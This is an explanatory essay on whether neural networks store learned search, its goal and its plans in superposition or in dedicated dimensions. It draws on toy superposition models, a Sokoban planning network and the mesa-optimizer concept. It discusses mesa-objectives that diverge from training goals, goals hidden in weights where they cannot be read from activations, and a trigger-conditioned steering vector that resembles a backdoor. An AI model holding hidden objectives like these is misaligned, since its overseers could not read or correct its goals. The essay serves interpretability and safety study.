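# Would a neural network store learned search in superposition or in dedicated dimensions?

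## What does it mean to store a learned search in its own dimensions?

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs score well. Nobody specifies how the network should produce those outputs. Some trained networks plan, meaning they work out a sequence of future steps internally before producing the first one. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute, has a theory of how networks fit a lot of information into limited space. That theory bears on where a network would store a plan, or the goal behind it, and how hard it would be to find.

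In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, the player has to push every box on a grid onto a target square. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no planning algorithm built in. The network's internal state consists of 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right, and other channels represent the other directions in the same way. The researchers labelled 59 of the 96 channels as carrying the planned routes.

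Suppose an observer inspects the network mid-game without those labels. If the numbers that carry the plan carry nothing else, the observer can work out the plan by watching them for a while. If each number also carries bits of many unrelated things, the plan is still there but harder to pick out. The difference may not matter much in a small network that plays one game, but in a large language model the plan could be mixed with thousands of unrelated features.

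### Features, directions and neurons

When a network processes an input, each layer outputs a list of numbers called its activations. These change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Most interpretability work treats a list of *m* activations as a point in a space with *m* dimensions. A feature is a property that the network represents and uses, such as "the box will go right from here". Researchers usually assume that each feature has a direction in the space, along which earlier parts of the network write it and later parts read it. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, and their directions are w₁ and w₂, the activations are x₁w₁ + x₂w₂. To read the first feature, a later layer measures how far this sum extends along w₁.

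*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) treats this assumption as a useful approximation, not a universal law. Researchers have steered models by adding single directions to their activations, which supports the assumption. But they have also found features that curve through several dimensions or spread over several interacting subspaces.

A neuron is, loosely, one coordinate of the space, or one number in the list. Whether single coordinates mean anything depends on the layer. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the function makes the coordinates different from all other directions and features more likely to line up with them.

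This reason is also missing in one part of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer keeps one long vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the network would behave exactly the same if one rotated this vector and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match. The vector's coordinates should therefore be arbitrary.

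The coordinates of a real residual stream are not quite interchangeable. Some hold values up to twenty times larger than any other, which Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Models they trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers did about as well as before, so the special coordinates seem to be a by-product of training. It is still sensible to assume by default that most features lie along arbitrary directions. In a stream of 10,000 dimensions, such a feature puts roughly one percent of its strength on each coordinate, so nobody would find it by looking at coordinates one at a time.

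### Five features in two dimensions

A space with *m* dimensions has at most *m* directions at right angles to one another. Yet according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), networks with thousands of dimensions per layer seem to represent millions of concepts. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, under which networks represent features as overlapping directions, despite the errors this causes.

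Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this happening in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five, with a ReLU at the end. The result depended on the features' density and importance. Density is the share of inputs on which a feature is active, and a feature with low density is called sparse. Importance is how much the training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, rises when the network represents the feature badly. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones in directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were sparse, it kept more than two. When all five were equally important and each was active on 5% of inputs, their directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon.

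Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with strength 1. The readings along the five directions are then 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Adding a small negative offset and then applying the ReLU removes the four false readings. If features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, however, each reads only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, reads 0.62. These errors are called interference, and they occur when other active features with overlapping directions change a feature's reading.

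The network can store the five features in superposition because they are rarely active at the same time. If they are independent and each is active on 5% of inputs, two or more are active together on about 2.3% of inputs. An always-active feature among them would coincide with every appearance of the others.

Feature capacity measures how much of a dimension a feature has to itself. It is the squared length of the feature's vector, divided by the sum of the squared overlaps between that vector, scaled to length 1, and every feature's vector, including its own. In the pentagon, each feature's capacity is 1 / (1 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.65 + 0.65), or 0.4, so the five features together use exactly two dimensions. A feature that the network does not represent has capacity 0. A feature with capacity 1 has a dedicated dimension, meaning that its vector is at right angles to every other feature's vector.

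The toy networks dropped some features, stored some in shared dimensions, and gave others their own dimensions, depending on how often each feature was active and how important it was. Elhage and colleagues warned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

### A dedicated dimension need not be a neuron

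A search can have its own dimensions without having its own neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. If a network stores two features on two neurons, one each, and the whole arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. Someone checking neurons one by one would call both polysemantic, the usual word for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. But the features' directions are still at right angles, so a reading along one picks up nothing of the other, and each feature still has its own dimension.

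Finding that a network's planning neurons also respond to other things would not show that the plan is in superposition. Showing that would also require knowing the directions of the other features, which are usually unknown in a trained network.

In an intermediate arrangement, a search might occupy a block of dimensions that no outside feature uses, while its own features overlap with each other inside the block. The toy networks did something similar on a small scale. Their features often formed pairs or triangles, with overlap inside each group and none between groups. If two hundred search features were packed into fifty private dimensions, there might be no dedicated dimension in the strict sense, but the search would still be separate from the rest of the network. Someone who found the block would have isolated the search but could not yet interpret it.

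### Mesa-optimizers

Learned search here means a procedure acquired in training that generates or compares possible plans and selects among them by an internal criterion. A closely related concept in AI safety is the mesa-optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. The training algorithm is an optimizer by this definition because it searches through possible weights. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is the mesa-objective.

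Programmers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It might learn to search for routes to doors, or for routes to red things. Both objectives lead to the same behaviour in the training mazes, and they would lead to different behaviour only if the doors were another colour, such as blue. Watching the agent during training would therefore not show which objective it had learned, but reading the mesa-objective from its activations might. That makes it important for safety to know where the network stores the objective and what else it stores in the same dimensions.

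Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer by the algorithm the network runs, not by what it achieves. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. They apply the term to the whole network and caution against picturing a mesa-optimizer as a subagent or subsystem inside it. Their definition therefore gives no reason to expect the search to have its own dimensions.

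They thought it would be hard to tell whether a given model qualifies, partly because "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. The Sokoban network is an example. It extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, cuts back those that run into obstacles, and lets stronger routes suppress weaker ones. This looks like search, but it is debatable whether a route's strength counts as a score on an "explicitly represented" objective. We can use the broader term without settling that question.

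### Goal, working state and procedure

"Where does the network store its search?" runs together three questions, and superposition theory does not apply to them equally.

In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) separate the goal of a search, which is what it looks for, from the search algorithm. In A\*, a standard method for finding routes, the goal is a coordinate given to the algorithm as an input. Given a different coordinate, the same algorithm finds a route to a different place. They argue that any general-purpose search would have to take its goal as an input in this way. Such a goal has to be present in the activations while the network runs, so it can have a direction. A network that always searches for the same goal could instead have it built into the weights, and then there may be no direction for the goal, dedicated or shared.

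The working state consists of the candidate plans, their scores and any partial results. It exists only while the network is computing, and it changes from one input to the next. In the Sokoban network, the route channels hold it. Superposition theory was developed to describe quantities of this kind.

The procedure is the set of rules for extending, comparing and discarding plans, and it is stored in the weights. Taufeeque and colleagues found much of it in small grids of weights that copy a high number one square further along a channel's direction, which lengthens the route by a step. These weights are present on every input, even when there is nothing to plan, so the toy models' notion of density does not apply to them. But we can ask whether the same weights also do unrelated work.

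Even in this one network, the goal seems to be split between activations and weights. Eight channels mark the positions of objects, mostly the targets, so the activations represent which squares need boxes. The weights seem to encode that those squares are worth reaching, because they start routes at the targets and extend them backwards.

### Exposed or mixed in

A network might store a learned search in dedicated dimensions if its task calls for planning on nearly every input. The search's goal would be active nearly all the time, because every comparison between plans uses it, and misreading it would spoil every decision that depends on it. The goal would therefore be dense and important, and features of that kind had their own dimensions in the toy networks. Ten dedicated dimensions would take up only a tenth of a percent of a 10,000-dimensional residual stream. If the goal had its own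 dimensions, an observer could read it without interference from other features and alter it without writing to any of them.

One reason to expect a network to store learned search in superposition is that dimensions are scarce. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the residual stream has about 100 times as many neurons before it as it has dimensions, and as many again after it. Search features are also likely to be rare. A language model may need to plan on only some tokens, and any particular plan is rarer still. Even in Sokoban, "push this box right twice, then down" is relevant in few positions. Rare features are the ones that superposition packs together.

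NicholasKees and janus have a separate reason to expect learned search to be hard to read. They argue that efficient search compresses its problem, and that the more compressed a representation is, the harder it is to tell from noise. Chess masters remember a familiar group of pawns as one unit, and a network's candidates might likewise be pointers into an internal vocabulary rather than recognisable moves. Compression is different from superposition, since a network could keep a compressed plan on a dedicated dimension, so a search with its own dimensions could still be hard to read. Others doubt that a network would contain a distinct search at all, rather than a large stack of heuristics.

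Both arguments rest on assumptions that could be false. The argument for dedicated dimensions holds only if the search is active often enough and matters enough. The argument for superposition holds only if overlapping plans survive interference long enough for the network to compare them. Both could also be right about different parts of the search, since a network might give its goal a dedicated dimension and store its candidate plans in superposition.

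No experiment seems to have been designed to decide between superposition and dedicated dimensions for learned search, so the available evidence comes from work with other purposes. The question joins two literatures that developed separately. The mesa-optimization paper predates the toy models by three years and defines mesa-optimization by the algorithm a network runs, without tying it to any layout in activation space. The toy models store or transform synthetic numbers and have neither plans nor goals. Even the Sokoban study aimed to explain how a network plans, rather than to measure how far the directions of its plan overlap with those of everything else it represents.

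## When does a network give a feature its own dimension?

The case for dedicated search dimensions relies on small networks in which dense, important features had their own dimensions. How dense and important a feature must be depends on the other features competing for dimensions. In the simplest toy network, a short formula gives the condition for a feature to get its own dimension.

### The toy model

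In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the input x is a list of n feature values. A matrix W compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and the transpose of the same matrix expands them back into n. The output is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where b is a bias, a constant that the network learns for each feature. Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. The product WᵀW contains the overlap wᵢ·wⱼ of every pair of directions, which determines how much feature j leaks into the reading of feature i.

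In the basic version, the features are independent. Each is zero on a fixed share of inputs and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The researchers set the importances by hand to represent how much the later layers of a real network would depend on each feature.

Without the ReLU, storing more than m features never lowers the loss, because the errors from overlap add at least as much loss as the extra features remove. The ReLU makes some overlaps harmless by turning an inactive feature's negative reading into zero, the correct value.

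One experiment had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were dense, the network again stored only as many as it had dimensions. As they became sparser, it began to store extra features in opposite pairs, starting with the less important ones. The most important features kept their own dimensions at first, but Elhage and colleagues found that at high sparsity all the features were in superposition.

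### Two features competing for one dimension

Elhage and colleagues then tested the case of two features and one dimension. They varied the importance of one feature from a tenth of the other's to ten times as much, varied the density of both from 1 down to 0.01, and trained ten networks at each setting. The network either dropped the varied feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored both features as opposite directions, W = [1, −1]. The borders between these outcomes looked sharp, and the researchers call crossing one a phase change, using the term loosely to mean a jump. The loss of each arrangement changes smoothly with density and importance, but the arrangement with the lowest loss switches where two losses cross.

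We can calculate the crossings for a network without a bias. Suppose a search feature has importance I and is active on a share q of inputs, while an unrelated feature has importance 1 and is active on a share p. The average square of a uniformly random value between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so dropping the search feature adds I·q/3 to the average loss and dropping the unrelated feature adds p/3.

If the two features share the dimension as opposite directions, the network stores the rival's value minus the search feature's. When only one is active, the ReLU recovers its value exactly. When both are active, the network underestimates the larger value by the smaller one and outputs zero for the smaller. Both errors therefore equal the smaller value, whose average square is 1/6, so the expected loss from sharing is p·q·(1 + I)/6.

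Reserving the dimension for the search means dropping the rival. That beats sharing when p/3 is less than p·q·(1 + I)/6, which simplifies to

q > 2/(1 + I).

The rival's density p cancels out. If the rival is active more often, dropping it adds more loss, but keeping it disturbs the search more often, and both effects grow at the same rate. With I = 3 and p = 0.05, the losses are as follows.

| Density of the search feature (q) | Drop the search | Drop the rival | Share |
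|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.00033 |

An always-active search feature gets the dimension, since sharing would add twice as much loss as dropping the rival. If the feature is active on 10% of inputs, sharing adds only a fifth as much loss as dropping the rival. Greater importance can make up for low density, but the importance needed rises quickly as density falls. A search feature active on 10% of inputs needs more than 19 times the rival's importance to get the dimension, and one active on 1% needs more than 199 times. A search feature that is only as important as its rival never gets it.

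The threshold depends on what values the features take. If an active feature always has the value 1, two active features cancel completely, and the threshold falls by half, to 1/(1 + I). Shi and colleagues analyze this case for two features of equal importance and density, and find that sharing a dimension is better when each is active less than half the time. Features like "the box will go right" may be closer to this on-or-off case than to features that take a range of values.

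The calculation also compares only three candidate arrangements. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved for the exact loss of the network without a bias. The best weights were often close but not identical to one of the three candidates, and some transitions were smooth. He also found a fourth arrangement, which he called the "confused feature" regime. When both features are dense and important, the network can represent them along nearly the same direction and output their average for each.

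This matters when the search feature's rival is also dense. With I = 3 and both features active on every input, merging them gives a loss of 0.17, half the loss from reserving the dimension for the search, although a bias would remove that advantage by supplying the dropped rival's average. If the rival is active on only 5% of inputs, merging gives about twenty times the loss of reserving. The simple threshold is therefore most reliable for a dense search feature among sparse rivals, which is also the case the argument for dedicated search dimensions concerns.

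### When the rivals can share with each other

If there is one dimension, the search can get it only if the network drops the other feature. Elhage and colleagues also tried three features in two dimensions. In that setup, the network can keep all three features by storing the two ordinary ones in opposite directions along one dimension, which leaves the other dimension free for the search.

If both competing features have importance 1 and density p, pairing them adds p²/3 to the loss. Pairing the search with one of them still adds p·q·(1 + I)/6. The search now keeps its dimension when q is greater than 2p/(1 + I), which is only 0.025 for I = 3 and p = 0.05. The search feature that was active on a tenth of inputs, and had to share in the one-dimensional case, therefore gets its own dimension here. It no longer has to be dense, as long as pairing it with another feature would add more loss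 than pairing the other two.

Whether a network can give a feature its own dimension depends on how crowded the layer is. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) trained the same kind of network with six features in five dimensions and with six in three. With five dimensions, a feature far more important than the rest got its own dimension, but with three, features stayed in superposition even when they were orders of magnitude more important than any other. A likely reason is that six features fit into three dimensions as three opposite pairs, so giving one feature its own dimension would mean dropping its partner or squeezing the other five into two dimensions. Language models seem to have many more features than dimensions, so they are probably closer to the three-dimensional case.

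Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied a much larger version, with 10,000 equally important features of which about 50 were active at a time. The network represented more features than it had dimensions at every width they tried, so features always shared dimensions. In narrow networks, some features were represented and others were dropped, even though all were statistically identical. As the width grew, the represented share rose continuously to 100%, so at this scale the network as a whole did not jump from one state to another. When some features were made more frequent than others, they were more likely to be represented and took up more space. Importance was equal throughout, so the results don't show what would happen to a few features that were both dense and far more important than the rest.

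### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis and colleagues treat a layer's dimensions as a budget and capacity as each feature's share of it. In symbols, the capacity of feature i is

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

"Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks" proves that the capacities of a layer's features, meaning the fraction of a dimension each one takes up, can't add up to more than the layer's width, m. A feature with its own dimension therefore leaves m − 1 dimensions for all the others.

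Training lowers the loss by moving capacity to the features where a little more of it helps most. At the optimum, a little more capacity would lower the loss equally for every feature that has only part of a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension only if the last bit of that dimension lowers the loss more than it would if given to any of these features. It gets no capacity if even the first bit would lower the loss more elsewhere. This holds for any loss that extra capacity never increases, provided the network can divide its capacity among features in every possible way.

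Features share dimensions only when capacity has diminishing returns, meaning that each additional fraction of a dimension given to a feature helps less than the one before. The network then does best by spreading capacity across features. If returns increase instead, it does best by giving each feature either a full dimension or none.

To find out which case applies, Scherlis and colleagues solved a second toy model, which computes Σ vᵢxᵢ², a weighted sum of squared features, with fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares its input, and the weight vᵢ represents the importance of feature i. The answer depends on the features' kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a feature with mean 0 and variance 1. Kurtosis is high when most of the variation comes from rare, large values. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

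When features have a kurtosis of 3 or below, the network gives each of the most important ones its own dimension and ignores the rest. Above 3, features of intermediate importance share dimensions. If a feature's values are spread evenly around zero when it is active, its kurtosis is 1.8 divided by its density, so its kurtosis is above 3 when its density is below 60%. At a density of 5%, the kurtosis is 36. Features above a certain importance then get full dimensions, and those with between 6% and 100% of that importance share.

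In this model, a feature that is important enough always gets its own dimension, however sparse the features are. Suppose one feature has weight V and all the others have weight 1. With six features in three dimensions, the threshold V must exceed is 1 at a kurtosis of 3, about 2.3 at a kurtosis of 36, and never more than 2.5. In general, the upper limit on this threshold is (N − 1)/(m − 1) for N features in m dimensions, or about 100 for a million features in 10,000 dimensions. In the two-feature calculation, the required importance has no such limit and keeps rising as the search gets rarer.

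The results conflict because the models have different tasks and measure importance differently. Scherlis and colleagues found that the crowded ReLU network, unlike their own model, kept very important features in superposition. Shi and colleagues caution that the kurtosis threshold is specific to one loss with independent features. Their model also gives every feature the same kurtosis, so it does not directly cover a search that is always active while the features competing with it are rarely active. The budget and the rule about diminishing returns are a safer basis for reasoning about other networks than the kurtosis threshold of 3.

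A network that uses its whole budget must arrange its feature directions in blocks at right angles to each other, so that features overlap only with others in the same block. A dedicated feature is a block of one, and the pairs and triangles in the ReLU networks are small blocks. The squaring network put all its shared features into one large block. Whether a search gets its own block may therefore depend as much on the task and the nonlinearity as on the search.

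The bound also helps check reported results. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) repeated the toy experiments with equal importance and reported that all 160 dense features had dedicated dimensions in a layer of 20, although at most 20 of them could. Bal's capacity formula omits scaling each vector to length 1, and without this step features that share dimensions evenly can score as dedicated. The error does not affect another of Bal's findings, which concerns 20 features in 20 dimensions, where no feature needs to share. When each feature was active on only 1% of inputs, about 82% of features still overlapped after 1,500 training steps, but the overlap was gone after 8,000. Rare features appear in few training examples, so a rare search feature could share a dimension only because training had not yet separated it from the others.

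### Features that occur together

The calculations so far assume that features are independent, but the parts of a search are unlikely to be. When a network is planning, the goal, the candidate plans and their scores are probably all active at once.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on sets of features that are always active or inactive together. The networks tended to put these features at right angles to each other. When there were too few dimensions for that, they put the features in similar directions, so that each raised the others' readings instead of cancelling them. In a larger network with two such sets, the features within each set were nearly at right angles, even though the network as a whole was in superposition.

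This follows from the two-feature calculation, because the loss from sharing a dimension depends on how often both features are active at once, which is p·q only if they are independent. If they are not, reserving the dimension for the search feature is better than sharing it when the search feature is active on more than 2/(1 + I) of the inputs on which the other feature is active. A search that runs on 2% of a language model's tokens could meet this condition for features that also occur only on those tokens, but it could still share dimensions with little loss with features that are active on other tokens.

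As a result, the search might appear to have dedicated dimensions whenever it runs. Someone who recorded activations only while the network was planning would find the search features separated and could miss their overlap with features from other contexts. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point about safety claims, which have to hold for all inputs, including unfamiliar ones. Finding separate directions on some inputs doesn't guarantee that such a claim holds for all of them.

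When a network has far fewer dimensions than features, correlated features can merge. In a toy model with six features in three correlated pairs and only two dimensions, sparse features formed a hexagon, with the features in each pair next to each other. As the features became denser, each pair gradually collapsed into its principal component, the single direction that captures most of their joint variation. For features a and b this is (a + b)/√2, and the network loses the difference, (a − b)/√2. If a and b were the scores of two plans, a search would need that difference to choose between them. But the toy loss only measures how well the network recovers each value separately. If the task required comparing the scores, training would favor keeping the difference, perhaps as its own feature.

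Features that are never active together can share a dimension with almost no interference. For example, "this box will go left next" and "this box will go right next" exclude each other, so a network could store them as opposite directions. Neither would have a dedicated dimension by the strict definition, but the sign of the activation along that dimension would show which one is active.

### Unequal density and changing importance

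Elhage and colleagues also varied the density of one feature in the pentagon of five equally important features. The other four moved away from it when it became denser and toward it when it became sparser. Below a certain density, the network stopped representing that feature and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. A modest increase in density therefore gave a feature a larger share of a dimension, but not a whole one.

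In *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, Jain (2024) varied density and importance together, also with five features in two dimensions. When the most important features were also the densest, they got dedicated dimensions, and the less important ones shared dimensions or were dropped. Every feature the network kept was in superposition when the most important features were the sparsest. Both results fit the two-feature calculation, in which a feature needs density as well as importance to get its own dimension.

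When features were equally important, however, the networks dropped the densest ones, which surprised Jain. One commenter suggested that dense features take up so much room that a network does better to store several sparse ones instead. Another suggested that the bias was already predicting features that were nearly always active. Both explanations are compatible with the results of Guo and colleagues. Nearly all of their features were rare, so even the more frequent ones left room for others and were hard to predict with a constant. A feature may therefore need more than high density to be represented at all.

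A feature's importance can also change from one input to the next. For example, a network might keep track of a possible route at all times but use it only when deciding where to move. Such a feature can still interfere with one that matters only at other times, because if both are active, each distorts the network's reading of the other when that reading is needed. When importance varies independently of the features' values, only its average affects the expected loss. Giving a dimension to a feature with importance 30 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest therefore lowers the expected loss as much as giving one to an otherwise identical feature with a constant importance of 3.

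Toy networks with 20 features and ten dimensions support this. When importance switched at random between two halves of the feature list, the trained networks looked much like networks with fixed importance. Features shared dimensions more only when they went to zero outside their own context. A network that switches off a search's plans when it isn't using them therefore makes those plans sparser and easier to store in superposition.

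Sometimes neither density nor importance explains why a feature gets its own dimension. Neubauer and Assis trained thousands of networks with six features and two dimensions, across a range of sparsities. From random starting points, training often settled on worse solutions than the best they knew of. For the densest inputs they tested, one of the two good solutions gave one feature its own dimension and put the other five in the second. Nothing made that feature more important than the others. The networks seemed to get stuck in this arrangement when one of the biases started out large by chance, so a dedicated dimension is weak evidence that a feature matters.

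### What the toy models assume

Each toy network receives predefined features as separate entries in a list and is trained only to return their values. A search has to pick a good plan, so an error in a plan's score does no harm unless it changes which plan is picked. Squared error could therefore overstate the harm from interference when one plan is far ahead and understate it when two are nearly tied. The importance of a score would then depend on the other scores, whereas in the toy models it is a number that the researchers choose.

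The toy networks also read each feature along the direction they write it on. Real layers can learn to read along a different direction, one that picks up less of the other features. Shi and colleagues show that if reading is purely linear, the directions are spread as evenly as possible, and the features vary independently by equal amounts, the best separate reading directions reduce the total error by a factor of n/m, the number of features per dimension. This weakens the pressure towards dedicated dimensions. Search may strengthen it again, because a search reads and rewrites its state many times, and errors could build up over steps that the toy model doesn't have.

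Thresholds such as 2/(1 + I) may not carry over to real networks, because they change with features' values and the number of competing features. A more dependable conclusion is that a search feature is more likely to get its own dimension if misreading it greatly increases the loss, if it is active at the same time as the features it competes with, and if those features can share dimensions with each other.

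## Which parts of a learned search would be always active and important?

A learned search has several parts, which differ in how often they are active and how much the loss depends on them. The argument for dedicated search dimensions simplifies this by treating search as a single thing that is dense and important. A planning network has to keep track of the current state of its problem, the plans it is considering and some measure of how good they are. It also needs a goal to compare the plans against, and it may have a signal that a search is under way. Whether a part needs its own dimension also depends on how much it varies, which the two-feature calculation left out.

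### Features that never change

Elhage and colleagues point out that a toy network can drop a feature and still use its bias to output the feature's average value. The loss from dropping the feature is therefore its importance times its variance, the average squared distance from its mean.

A feature that is always active and takes uniformly random values between 0 and 1 has an average square of 1/3 but a variance of only 1/12. The bias can supply the feature's average value, which removes three quarters of the loss from dropping the feature. If the feature always has the same value, its variance is zero, and dropping it adds no loss, however important it is.

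If a feature is active on a fraction q of inputs and its active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its variance is q/3 − q²/4. If its value is always 1 when active, its variance is q(1 − q). The table gives the loss from dropping such a feature when its importance is 1.

| Density (q) | Varying values, no bias | Varying values, with bias | On or off, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0 |
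| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.104 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0099 |

The bias makes a large difference for common features with varying values, but little for rare ones, because their average is close to zero. With the bias, dropping an always-active feature with varying values adds no more loss than dropping one that is active on a third of inputs.

A network can even do better by giving a dimension to a rare feature instead of an always-active one that varies little. Suppose the always-active feature is three times as important but only ranges from 0.8 to 1, while the rare feature is active on 5% of inputs. The loss is 0.010 if the rare feature gets the dimension and 0.016 if the always-active feature does.

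The same reasoning works in deeper networks. Suppose the activations are h + g, where g is a constant vector that encodes the goal, and the next layer computes A(h + g) + b. This equals Ah + (Ag + b), and Ag + b is a constant bias. A network with activations h and bias Ag + b would therefore produce exactly the same outputs.

A search might also multiply the goal with something else. For example, the network could score a plan by computing gᵀMp, where g is the goal vector, p is the plan vector, and the matrix M determines how plans and goals match up. If g is fixed, gᵀM is a fixed row of weights that the network can apply directly to p, so the goal is encoded in the weights that score the plans.

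A constant goal can be very important, since changing the weights that encode it could change everything the network does. But it carries no information about the input, so the network does not need a dimension for it, though it might use one if it has dimensions to spare.

### Fixed goals and changing goals

The rewards in Sokoban include both kinds of goal. The player loses 0.1 points for each step in every puzzle, while the target squares are in different places each time. Taufeeque and colleagues found channels for the targets, but the activations in the path channels don't get weaker as a route gets longer. The preference for short routes comes from the weights, which extend routes only a few squares at a time. A shorter route therefore usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses its competitors. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

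Something similar can happen when developers fine-tune a language model (train it further on a narrow task). In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to always choose the riskier of two options, or always the safer one. They used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They measured what this addition contributed to the activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The 40 vectors all lay almost along a single line. Training one fixed vector and adding it just before the model's answer worked at least as well as LoRA, so a bias was enough to produce the new preference.

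This result only suggests what might happen to a mesa-objective, because a preference for risk is not the goal of a search. It also suggests that a constant goal could leave a readable trace. The "safe" vector made "cautious", "lowering" and related words in several languages more likely. The researchers suspect that the model already had a direction for the concept and that training pushed the activations along it. If so, a constant goal would be stored along a direction that the network also uses for other purposes. In another task, where the model had to learn what an unnamed function does, repeated training runs produced quite different vectors, so there may be no single direction to look for.

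A constant vector can produce behaviour that depends on context. Wang and colleagues also trained a vector to make the model choose riskily only when the prompt contained a trigger. They added the same vector to the last token every time, yet the model behaved correctly on nearly all new examples of the same kind. The vector seems to change what the last token attends to, so that the token picks up the trigger if there is one. So a network that switches between two goals may not need a goal feature that changes, as long as the input already distinguishes the two cases.

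We might therefore not be able to read a mesa-objective from the activations. An agent that had learned to look for red things instead of doors would do so in every maze. Its objective would be extremely dense and important, but it would also be constant, so the agent could store it entirely in its weights.

A bias can't specify a goal that varies, because it is the same for every input. A language model gets a new task in nearly every conversation, so if it searches for ways to do the task, it has to represent the task in its activations. Some goal is then always active, but each particular goal is sparse. With a thousand equally common goals, each is active on 0.1% of inputs.

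Mutually exclusive goals can also share dimensions. In principle, two dimensions can hold any number of them, as directions spaced evenly around a circle. With 100 goals, if one is active with strength 1, the projection onto each neighbouring goal's direction is 0.998, so a bias and a ReLU can separate them only if the activations contain almost no noise. A real network would probably use more than two dimensions, but it could still use far fewer than one per goal. It would likely reserve a small block of dimensions for goals without dedicating a dimension to any individual goal.

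### State, plans and scores

Every plan depends on the current state of the problem, which keeps changing. But the state consists of many features, most of them sparse. In a Sokoban puzzle with four boxes on a ten-by-ten board, a given square contains a box 4% of the time on average. The network also needs the state for decisions that involve no search, so even if the state had dedicated dimensions, finding them would not isolate the search.

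Features for individual plans are even sparser. Suppose a network is always planning and evaluates ten plans at a time, out of the 10,000 it can represent. If each plan has its own feature and all are equally common, each feature is active only 0.1% of the time.

The network can avoid this by building plans from common pieces, as the Sokoban network does with its path channels. A ten-by-ten board has 400 combinations of square and direction. If the routes in a typical position use 20 of them, each is active about 5% of the time.

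Constraints are another kind of shared piece. NicholasKees and janus describe how people often search over constraints instead of solutions. A chess player may look for threats that any good plan has to deal with, and someone planning a long trip will probably have to book a flight and get to an airport wherever they are going. A feature for such a constraint would be active more often than a feature for any one complete plan that satisfies it, so it would be more likely to get its own dimension. But an observer looking for complete plans could miss it.

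How often a score feature is active depends on what it scores. If every plan has its own score feature, the scores are as sparse as the plans. But a network could also keep one feature for the score of the best plan so far. This feature would be active whenever the search ran, it would take many values, and misreading it could make the network choose the wrong plan. It would therefore be the part of the working state most likely to get a dedicated dimension.

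But a network doesn't have to represent scores separately from plans. In the Sokoban network, the same activation represents both a piece of the plan and something like its score, so there is no separate score dimension. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these activations to a Q function, which estimates how good an action is in a given situation.

### Searches that run only some of the time

If a network searches on only some inputs, the parts used only for search are active less often. Small language models seem to work this way. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma-2-2B on short programming tasks. A case counted as planning if the model represented a later token in advance and that representation influenced the tokens leading up to it. The model planned on some tasks and improvised on others, and there was no clear rule for which. It also improvised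 on a poetry task where earlier work had found planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Gemma sometimes planned towards a wrong answer, or had several plans and picked the wrong one. This also lowers the average importance of the plan features. A network gains little from representing a plan precisely if the plan is wrong, or if improvising would have produced the same output.

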